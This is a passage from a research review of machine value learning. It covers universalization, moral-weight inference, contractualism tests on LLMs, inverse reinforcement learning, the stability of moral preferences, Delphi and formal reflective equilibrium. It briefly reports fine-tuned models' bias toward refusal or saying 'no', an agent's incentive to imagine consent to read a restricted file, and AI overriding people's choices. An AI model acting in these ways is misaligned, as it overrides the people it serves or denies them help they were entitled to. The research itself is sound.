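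Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. In a second experiment with 250 people, the other vacationers always wanted the hook but refused it out of commitment to traditional fishing. The scenarios differed only in whether the fish would die out if too many people used the hook. When the fish would die out, 51 percent of participants accepted John's plan, compared with 93 percent when they wouldn't. In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat and would have lost nothing if the fish disappeared. The number of interested people still mattered, so participants were thinking of everyone's welfare and not just John's.

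People differed widely in ways these averages don't show. When participants judged the case with six different numbers of interested people, 55 percent always found John's act acceptable and 18 percent never did. Only the remaining 27 percent changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to suffer. The first two experiments also excluded about 40 percent of recruits for failing questions about the story, and many of these recruits may have doubted its rather artificial premises. There is good evidence that some people universalize, but a value learner that applied the formula to everyone would misdescribe most people.

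Levine and colleagues chose problems with a threshold because other theories can't explain people's judgments about them. They don't claim that universalization is the main way people judge. Few people would explain why punching someone is wrong by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Researchers also have to tell the model which rule to universalize. John's act falls under "everyone may use the hook", but also under "everyone named John may use the hook", and the second rule would do little damage.

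### Inferring a person's weights

The models described so far start from a general way of judging. A value learner serving one person must also estimate how much that person cares about each consideration, possibly from only a few answers. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, collected such answers by showing each visitor 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. By October 2017, it had over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people.

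Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used these data to extend a theory by Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. In that theory, people choose between outcomes by placing weights on abstract considerations such as kinship or reciprocity, and they learn the weights by observing and dealing with others. Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by features of the people it saves, such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. If f₁, f₂ and so on count these features, and w₁, w₂ and so on are a person's weights, the utility of an outcome is

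u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

and the probability of swerving is 1 / (1 + e^(u(stay) − u(swerve))).

Eight answers are too few to estimate 18 separate weights. The model therefore assumes that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country, and it estimates the individual and the group together. A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a group's average weight on saving the young is 2, with a variance of 1, and one member's own answers suggest a weight of 0, with a variance of 3. The best estimate counts each figure in inverse proportion to its variance:

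(2/1 + 0/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 1.5.

If further answers reduce the second variance to 1/3, the estimate falls to 0.5. The model also learns which weights are correlated, so it can infer that someone who prioritizes infants probably prioritizes pregnant women too.

In the test, the model learned from the first eight answers of up to 128 respondents and predicted the other five. Its accuracy improved as the number of respondents grew, and modelling people as individuals and as members of a group each improved accuracy too. The model also identified hard cases, since 1,727 American respondents took longer over the dilemmas where it put the probability of swerving close to one half.

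Borrowing from the group disadvantages people who disagree with it. After a few answers, the model in the example attributes to a dissenter three quarters of the majority's concern for the young, and a system that acted on this would serve her badly until she had corrected it many times. The model also weighs only the considerations its designers have listed. Its features describe who is saved but not whether a death is a means, so it could not distinguish the loop case from the switch case.

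In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used the same data to address another weakness of moral psychology. Experiments often identify principles that affect people's judgments, but the findings fail to generalise to situations where the principles conflict. Agrawal and colleagues used machine learning to improve a simple model step by step until it predicted well, while keeping it simple enough to interpret.

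### Resource-rational contractualism

Contractualism defines what is right as what the affected parties would agree to under fair conditions. Negotiating every decision would take far too long, and even simulating the negotiation takes effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) therefore proposes that an AI system approximate such agreements by whichever method best balances accuracy against time and effort. The proposal builds on a theory that people do the same. Its main moral defence is that an agreement from which everyone benefits avoids imposing one party's values on the rest.

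The methods form a grid. One dimension is how the bargain takes place, and the other is how much it settles at once.

| What the bargain settles | People bargain | The system simulates a bargain | The system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do in this case | A citizens' assembly debates the case | Virtual bargaining | Precedents |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A public health body negotiates priorities | Working out how much weight an act would imply | Stored weights, such as equal ones |
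| Which rules to follow | A legislature makes law | Universalization | Stored rules |

In the grid, effort and accuracy both tend to fall from left to right and from top to bottom. Actual negotiation about the case comes closest to the ideal, and applying a stored rule takes the least effort. The grid thus includes universalization, along with the rules and weighted consequences of other theories, as shortcuts to the same goal.

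Modelling what people would agree to also helps to explain when to make exceptions to a rule. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and is happy for it to go on late. A system that only stored the rule would stop the party, while one that treated the rule as a rough summary of what the neighbours would agree to could let it continue.

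### Choosing a method

To measure how good an agreement is, Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash. For an arrangement x among N people, it is

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x),

where Δuᵢ(x) is how much person i gains compared with not cooperating. The product favours balanced gains. If two people each gain 5, it is 25, but if one gains 9 and the other 2, it is only 18, although the total gain is higher. It makes sense only when everyone gains, since two losses also multiply to a positive number.

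The system then chooses the method m that maximises

E[Nash product of xₘ − C(m, xₘ)],

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method produces, C is the cost of using it, and E is an average over the system's uncertainty about what people want. For example, an AI assistant has to allocate a car that Ana and Ben share. A stored rule of alternate days gives each of them a gain of 4, so the product is 16. A simulated negotiation would discover that Ana needs the car on a particular day and that Ben doesn't mind swapping, which raises her gain to 5 and the product to 20. If applying the rule costs 1 and simulating the negotiation costs 6, the rule scores 16 − 1 = 15 and the negotiation 20 − 6 = 14. The assistant should follow the rule, because the better arrangement isn't worth the effort of finding it.

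If the stakes were twice as high, the gains would be 8 and 8 under the rule and 10 and 8 after bargaining. The scores would be 63 and 74, so the assistant should simulate the negotiation. This fits the idea that important decisions deserve more thought, but the formula has a flaw. Measuring utility in units half as large would also double the gains, without changing the stakes. Even if the costs doubled too, the scores would be 62 and 68, so the choice of method depends on an arbitrary unit. The problem comes from subtracting a cost from the product. Nash's original solution avoids it, because changing the units never changes which arrangement has the largest product. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise their idea, and another version might avoid the problem.

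A deeper difficulty is that different rows of the grid can give opposite answers. If the six people in the footbridge case negotiate about that case, the stranger will not agree to die, so nobody may push him. But if they agree on a rule before they know who will be where, and care only about surviving, they should all vote for pushing, because each has a five in six chance of being on the track. Levine and colleagues treat the bargain about the particular case as the ideal and the rule as an approximation. Many contractualists would object, because they think morality consists of general principles.

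### Testing it on language models

Levine and colleagues tried the approach on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 cases in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to the property of a neighbour who can't be reached. In a hard case, Hank would get $1 million for replacing one of the neighbour's flowers with a plastic one. The researchers counted "yes" as correct because he could easily compensate the neighbour. In an easy case, he would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains, and they counted "no" as correct.

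The main test used 240 similar cases about AI agents, half of them hard. In one hard case, a research assistant can win a $1 million grant only by reading a colleague's restricted file. A misconfigured folder has left the file open, and the colleague cannot be reached. In the easy version, the file contains confidential genetic data and reading it would save about 15 minutes.

The models answered under four prompts. One asked for a bare yes or no, one told the model to apply simple rules, and one told it to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told it to choose between rules and negotiation according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. Applying rules used little text and worked well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. Simulating a negotiation was almost always correct but used the most text. When the models could choose, they were highly accurate on easy cases while using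 little text, and they tended to switch to negotiation on hard ones. Bare answers used very little text and were reasonably accurate, though less so on hard cases. Choosing a method helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

The experiment shows that a prompt can make a model apply its effort selectively. It is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the researchers used the contractualist standard to set the correct answers and, in the bargaining prompt, told the models to treat that standard as morality. The correct answer was "yes" in every hard case and "no" in every easy one, so a model could have scored perfectly just by comparing the size of the benefit with the size of the harm. The researchers also didn't compute Nash products.

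In the restricted file example, the colleague might well have agreed, but imagining that agreement is not the same as getting consent, and an AI agent trying to get the grant has an incentive to imagine that the colleague would agree. A cautious designer could treat the chance of misjudging the colleague as a drawback of simulated bargaining, which would make the agent keep to the rule more often.

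### Bargaining in human judgment

*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews experimental evidence that people reason this way. In one experiment, a stranger offers someone money to paint an absent neighbour's house blue. Many participants thought taking the money was acceptable if it was enough to compensate the neighbour, and they were more willing to break the rule when the neighbour was described as reasonable. They also thought it better to compensate the neighbour than to give the money to charity, which a simple concern for total welfare doesn't explain. In a follow-up that varied the stakes, about a third of participants switched between rules and bargaining, a third only bargained and a third only followed rules. Resource-rational contractualism predicts switching, so it describes only part of the sample well.

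Le Pargneux also describes five experiments in which two people would both benefit if either of them did something unpleasant, such as travelling to a client's office. Participants' moral judgments favoured the person with more bargaining power, for example the one with better alternatives. Maximising the Nash product also favours that person. If two people divide 10 units and neither gets anything without a deal, the product is largest when each gets 5. If one of them could get 4 elsewhere, it is largest when that person gets 7 and the other gets 3.

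This helps the Nash product describe some people's judgments, but also makes it more doubtful as a moral standard. Levine and colleagues require that agreements be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but a person can have poor alternatives even if nobody coerced them. A designer could measure gains from a fairer starting point than the actual one, but would then have to decide what people were entitled to before the bargaining began.

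## Learning moral values from what people say and do

A woman who would flip the switch in the trolley problem but refuses to push the stranger off the footbridge may believe that pushing him would be wrong. Or she may care only about how many people die, and fail to act on that because pushing someone horrifies her. An AI acting on her values should refuse to push in the first case and push in the second. Her behaviour is the same in both, so a value learner needs some other basis for deciding which explanation is right.

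### Goals and ways of planning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour. It looks for a reward function (a rule that scores each action in each situation) that would explain what a person does. This requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions, usually that they choose the best action or that they choose better actions more often. But people make systematic mistakes, so a learner has to infer the mistakes along with the goals.

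Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including all her biases. If R is her reward function, p is her planner and π is what she would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because this is true even if the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

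Suppose the woman again gives pushing a total of −2, with +4 for the lives saved and −6 for the act. At least five explanations fit her choices, and an AI that adopted her goal would behave differently under each.

| What she wants | How she plans | What the AI would do on the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Few deaths, and no pushing | Well | Refuse to push |
| Few deaths | Well, except when horror stops her | Push |
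| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Refuse to push, and copy all her other choices |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Many deaths, and pushing | By always picking the option she likes least | Push, but leave the switch alone |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd ones in the bottom three rows. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the woman's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for that behaviour. "She wants to do exactly what she does" and "she wants nothing" add only a line or two to such a program, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation also has to specify which choices are mistakes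 and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation in the last row is only two minus signs longer than the realistic one, so simplicity barely distinguishes the woman's values from their exact opposite.

The proof about the absurd explanations holds for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are much longer. In support, they point out that cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that nobody has found a simple theory of human rationality in thousands of years. The conjecture is plausible, and the problem of opposite values remains even if it is false. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether evolution could help, by treating biases as behaviour that was sensible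 in ancestral environments. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

### Assuming a model of error

Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming a particular model of error. A common one is noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often. Under the formula that Kim and colleagues used for the Moral Machine, the woman, whose total for pushing is −2, would push about 12 percent of the time. A learner could work out that lives contribute +4 and pushing −6 by comparing her answers about the footbridge and the switch. But the formula gives the same predictions whether the −6 is a value or a distortion.

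An assumed model can also be slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before they lead to faulty conclusions about the reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. Noisy rationality shows one way this could happen. The formula implies that refusing to push is better by 6.9 units if someone refuses 99.9 percent of the time, but by only 4.6 if she refuses 99 percent of the time. Lapses of attention in fewer than one answer in a hundred would therefore reduce the estimate by a third.

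*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives more reason for optimism. It also proves that tiny errors in the model can be very misleading, but it identifies conditions under which the error in the inferred rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the model. In its experiments with several biases, better models of people consistently led to better estimates of their rewards. This is a good reason to study human error, but the result does not cover cases where several reward functions fit equally well, such as the footbridge case.

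### Wording and order

A value learner could ask the woman what she thinks is right instead of inferring it from her choices. But people's answers to moral questions depend on details that almost everyone considers irrelevant. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first, and only 22 percent chose it.

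A learner that took every answer literally would conclude that people will take more risks to prevent deaths than to save lives, although these are the same thing.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people, and reported in 2012 that the order affected both groups' judgments to a similar degree. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so unstable judgments about cases can lead to unstable principles. In a 2015 follow-up, they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce order effects or framing effects (effects of wording). Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were affected just as much.

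### The same question on another day

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

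When one patient was clearly the better candidate, people in the larger study picked their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time. For three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time. In one of these pairs, an underweight patient would gain 10 years of life, supported one elderly relative and had waited five years. The other patient was obese, would gain 20 years, supported nobody and had waited three. If someone picks her usual choice 86 percent of the time, two of her answers to the same pair will differ about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). So a survey that asks only once will record many answers that people would not repeat.

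Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of these inconsistencies. For the pair just described, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they made it. They were also less consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. This makes value learning harder, because close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another.

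Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73 percent. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had much more data. When the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, models of single sessions agreed only 89 percent of the time, so real inconsistency probably accounts for about half of the disagreement between two models of the same person.

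In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the patients differed in conflicting ways. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but dropped out earlier, so the sample may be unusually conscientious.

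The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent weights both shifted a lot than for people whose answers and apparent weights both stayed steady. For the unsteady group, predictions got worse over time in three of four tests. An AI that learned these people's values once and never asked again would gradually get worse at predicting their answers, although the experiment lasted only about two weeks.

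### Noise or a change of mind

A learner should ignore a changed answer if the person was tired, and follow it if she has changed her mind. The usual measure of stability cannot distinguish these two cases. Someone who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times gets the same score, 50 percent, as someone who alternates between them. The first pattern looks more like a change of mind, though it doesn't prove one.

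Many participants in Keswani and colleagues' experiment relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their late answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, even when collected over a long period. Some training methods give more weight to recent answers, which does harm if the person was getting tired. Others try to filter out noise, which does harm if the person was still working out what mattered to them.

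A person who regards two patients as equally deserving may also pick a different one each time without being inconsistent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients, so a system making such decisions should at least recognise when the person it learned from had no real preference.

Interviews provide evidence about people's values that their choices alone do not. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked participants for their reasons, and two then changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but changed their mind after noticing that the hours seemed to indicate quality of life. A learner could use that explanation in other cases. From the choices alone, it might have concluded that this person values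 productivity.

A learner could reasonably treat a changed answer as a change of mind if the person's later answers agree with each other, she can say what changed, and she stands by the new answer after seeing the old one. People do invent reasons, like Greene's friend who attributed her taste for tall men to their wit. But an invented reason often implies predictions about other cases, which the learner can check.

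### Delphi

Designers of Bayesian models of moral weights must list the relevant considerations in advance, but language models can respond to any case that someone can describe. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi, the best-known attempt to train a language model to make moral judgments. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, mostly made by educated white Americans. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

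Jiang and colleagues compare their approach in Delphi to a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher would collect many people's judgments and look for patterns in them. Delphi lacks the other half of reflective equilibrium, in which people use principles to correct the judgments.

On examples excluded from its training, Delphi matched the human labels 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. This doesn't show that Delphi understood morality better, because it had trained on judgments from the same collection and GPT-4 received no examples. GPT-3, an older model, improved from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when given a few examples, so much of the gap probably came from GPT-4 having no examples of how the collection labels things. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4.

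Delphi's mistakes are more informative. The researchers tested it on about 8,000 statements, each pairing a human right with one of 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Its answers disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements overall, but with 6.1 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2 percent. Delphi had apparently learned both how people treat the poor and how they think the poor should be treated, and the wording determined which of these its answers reflected.

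To count these disagreements as errors, the researchers had to assume that every group should have every right, an assumption they did not derive from the 1.7 million judgments. They then collected more judgments about questions that Delphi had answered badly, and training on these reduced the rate of disagreement from 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent.

Trivial differences in wording also changed Delphi's verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* cites its verdicts that torturing a cat "in secret" is cruel but that doing so "if others don't see it" is okay. The paper uses Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that such failures don't discredit learning from crowds. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. This supports using crowds for easy cases, but in hard cases each person might be right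 only 40 percent of the time, and the majority would then be right about 2 percent of the time. People who share an inherited aversion also don't judge independently, so a crowd's verdict on the footbridge case would be much less reliable than the theorem suggests.

### Amplified omission bias

General-purpose language models reproduce some patterns in human moral judgment without special training. In *A moral Turing test*, two old versions of GPT-3.5 were, like people, less likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save several when the harm was up close. But models can exaggerate such patterns. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they more often endorsed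 doing nothing over acting. They were also more altruistic when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

In a second experiment with nearly 500 people, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put, while people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias says "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The researchers think the bias probably comes from fine-tuning, the additional training that companies use to make models behave well.

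The term "omission bias" assumes that the difference between acting and not acting is morally irrelevant, which many deontologists would deny. But a model that gives the difference more weight than people do misrepresents them, whether their view is a bias or a principle. Answering "no" to both questions about the roommate is a mistake on any moral view, because the two answers contradict each other.

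This experiment used models that are now well behind the best ones, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, so the size of the effect may have changed. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 models on general rather than moral decisions, answers were consistent with a known bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. Such answers were less common with larger models and more detailed prompts.

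These effects are difficult to measure. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers, and they argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments cannot stand. A "no" may reflect a model's opposition to the act, a bias towards options in a certain position, or a bias towards the word itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the bias into stance, position, word and verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes reliable moral evaluation as still an open problem, and adds that models' stated values can differ from those they act on.

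Removing every bias from a model would not solve the problem either. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that low bias is a poor sign of good decisions. A value learner without any human biases would also be worse at predicting what people say. It would be better to have a model that predicts people's answers accurately, biases included, and to decide separately which answers to act on.

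### Stating assumptions about error

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour, and propose building such assumptions into value learners. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake. Almost everyone would accept the assumption that people don't consistently aim for the opposite of what they want, which rules out the last row of the table. Most would also accept that if someone's answer changes with the wording of a question, at least one of the answers is mistaken.

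Assumptions like these don't settle whether the woman's horror at pushing is a value. For that, the learner would need a more contentious assumption, for example that an aversion counts as a value if she still endorses it once she understands what triggers it.

Knowing how a person reaches her decisions might help a learner work out what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has an excellent poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is acting very confident. If she is calculating the odds from the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she is reading Bob's behaviour, she expects to lose, and perhaps calls because she wants to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show which motive she had. A learner could use this only if it knew what each step in her brain stood for. Even then, it might discover that horror stopped the woman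 on the footbridge from pushing, but not whether she would want horror to stop her.

A learner that attributes too much to error can be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is not fully rational, an AI that maximises her supposed reward function can do better by overriding her choices. An AI that dismissed the woman's horror as a mistake could, on her behalf, kill a man she would never have pushed. A cautious designer might therefore treat a disputed aversion as a value until the person disowns it. That is also a moral choice, because in this case it would result in five deaths.

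### Collecting and filtering judgments

Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose that an AI learn only from quick moral judgments that people hold with confidence, measured by emotional arousal or by asking how right an answer feels. Confident judgments tend to be more stable, so this filter should exclude many answers that people would change the next day. But prejudices can also be confident and stable, so the filter may keep bad judgments. It would also discard the hesitation of someone who sees that two patients both have a strong claim to a kidney, which a system that allocates kidneys should take into account. It would be better to record confidence alongside each answer than to discard the uncertain ones.

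Cecchini and colleagues also suggest reducing bias while people are answering, by drawing attention to how a question is framed, telling people that an issue is controversial to make them less overconfident, and showing images that contradict stereotypes. They cite evidence that each technique works, but the evidence on framing conflicts with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that thinking about other descriptions of a case did not help. It is more dependable to ask the same question in several ways and check whether the answers agree. Showing images chosen to change people's attitudes requires researchers to decide beforehand which attitudes are prejudices.

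In the last step, researchers would give reasons for the remaining intuitions and criticise each other's arguments, because people judge others' arguments more accurately than their own. Cecchini and colleagues expect some conflicts to remain. For example, some people think that self-driving technology should mainly improve public transport, while others want it to preserve the freedom of owning a car. Cecchini and colleagues call a conflict reasonable if both sides have a cooperative view of the technology, good reasons, and intuitions that are provably free of bias, and they would leave such conflicts to politics. The footbridge disagreement might qualify, but researchers would first have to show that horror at pushing someone is not a bias, which is what the two sides disagree about.

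## Reflective equilibrium as an algorithm

Even after researchers have removed careless and biased answers, a person's remaining judgments can conflict with each other or with principles she accepts. In reflective equilibrium she resolves such conflicts by revising both her judgments and her principles, but Rawls described the method too loosely for a program to follow. Critics regard this vagueness as a fault in the method itself. Beisbart and Brun (2024) report in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that some critics object that the method only tells people to consider all their reasons and settle conflicts as they judge best, which any sensible person does anyway.

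In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Betz and Brun responded to such complaints with a formal model that a computer can run. They define what a person starts with, how good each combination of judgments and principles is, and how she moves from one combination to the next. If their definitions are acceptable, a learner could compute what she would think after reflection and use that as its value target.

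### Sentences, commitments and theories

The model begins with a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences relevant to a topic and their negations. A fixed list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and she need not have a view on every sentence in the pool. She can never accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can contradict each other less directly, for example when one implies the negation of another.

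A theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, and Beisbart and colleagues call these sentences its principles. Any sentence can be a principle, however specific. A theory must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from its principles.

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences, s₁ to s₇, whose meaning they leave open. The sentences can be read as claims about trolley cases:

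| Sentence | Possible reading | According to s₁ | According to s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Always act so that the fewest people die | True | False |
| s₂ | Rescue the larger group if that kills nobody, and never use a death as a means | False | True |
| s₃ | One should flip the switch | True | Silent |
| s₄ | One should divert the boxcar in the loop case | True | False |
| s₅ | One should rescue five drowning people rather than one | True | True |
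| s₆ | It is wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge | False | True |
| s₇ | It is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving one other | Silent | True |

No theory can contain both s₁ and s₂, because they disagree about the loop and the footbridge.

### Scoring a combination

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three criteria. Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. To calculate it, the program goes through the pool and adds up penalties:

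- 1 if the theory implies the opposite of a commitment;
- 1 if the person has a commitment on which the theory is silent;
- 0.3 if the theory implies something on which the person has no commitment.

The last penalty gives her a reason to accept what her theory implies. If d is the total penalty and N is the number of sentences, not counting negations, then

A = 1 − (d/N)².

Account falls with the square of the total mismatch, so small mismatches lower it very little. With seven sentences, one full mismatch lowers account by 1/49, and a second lowers it by a further 3/49.

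Systematicity rewards a theory for deriving a lot from a few principles. If it has p principles and implies q sentences, including the principles themselves, then

S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)².

An empty theory scores 0. Faithfulness measures how much the person has kept of her initial commitments. If she has dropped or reversed e of them, then

F = 1 − (e/N)².

Adding new commitments does not reduce faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for including faithfulness. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and a person who abandons too many of them may end up with a theory of a different topic.

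The achievement function combines the three scores:

Z = w_A × A + w_S × S + w_F × F,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. A combination with the highest possible Z is a global optimum. Beisbart and colleagues call it a full equilibrium if, in addition, the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

### Taking turns

The program starts from the initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. It holds the commitments fixed and searches all consistent theories for the one that gives the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed and searches all possible sets of commitments in the same way. When several options tie, it keeps the current one if that is among them and otherwise picks one at random. It repeats the two steps until a full round changes neither the theory nor the commitments.

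The process always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, and the program never returns to an earlier one, since every change after the first choice of theory raises Z. But it can stop short of a global optimum, because a better combination may be reachable only by changing the theory and the commitments at the same time.

### Resolving a contradiction

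In their example, Beisbart and colleagues weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10. In case B, one of their four cases, the person starts with commitments s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅. On the trolley reading, she thinks that one may never use a death as a means, but also that one should divert the boxcar in the loop case, where the death is a means. Her other two commitments are to flip the switch and to rescue the five drowning people.

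Suppose the program considers s₁ as her theory. It contradicts s₂, which costs 1. It also implies two things on which she has no view, s₁ itself and the negation of s₆, at 0.3 each. The total is 1.6, so

A = 1 − (1.6/7)² ≈ 0.948.

Systematicity is 1, because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1, because she hasn't revised anything yet. The result is

Z ≈ 0.35 × 0.948 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.982.

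Theory s₂ doesn't cover s₃, contradicts s₄ and implies three claims on which she has no view, so its penalty is 2.9 and its Z is only 0.940. No other theory scores higher than s₁, so the program chooses it.

It then revises her commitments. The table compares the starting point with two possible revisions, all with s₁ as the theory. The last column shows what happens if account and faithfulness swap weights.

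| Commitments | A | S | F | Z | Z with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ (start) | 0.948 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
| Add s₁ and not-s₆, keep s₂ | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Add s₁ and not-s₆, reverse s₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

With the original weights, the best option is to reverse s₂. The next round changes nothing, so the process stops at a full equilibrium. She has given up the rule against using a death as a means. She started with no view on pushing the stranger and now thinks it is not wrong. With the swapped weights, she would keep s₂ and the contradiction would remain.

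The program drops s₂ because that commitment fits badly with her others. It doesn't account for how sure she is of each one, although she might be more certain of s₂ than of the other three together. Beisbart and colleagues left out degrees of confidence to keep the model simple, and say they would be easy to add.

### A tie

In case C, the person starts with s₃ to s₇. She would flip the switch, divert the boxcar in the loop case and rescue the five drowning people, but thinks it wrong to push the stranger or to kill one person to save another. These judgments don't contradict each other, but neither s₁ nor s₂ implies all of them.

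At the first step, two theories tie for best. One consists of s₂ and s₃, the other of s₁ and s₇. Suppose the program randomly picks the first.

1. It brings her commitments into line with s₂ and s₃, so she now denies that one should divert the boxcar in the loop case.
2. It drops s₃ as a principle, because the gain in systematicity outweighs the loss in account.
3. It drops s₃ as a commitment, because nothing in her theory implies it any more.

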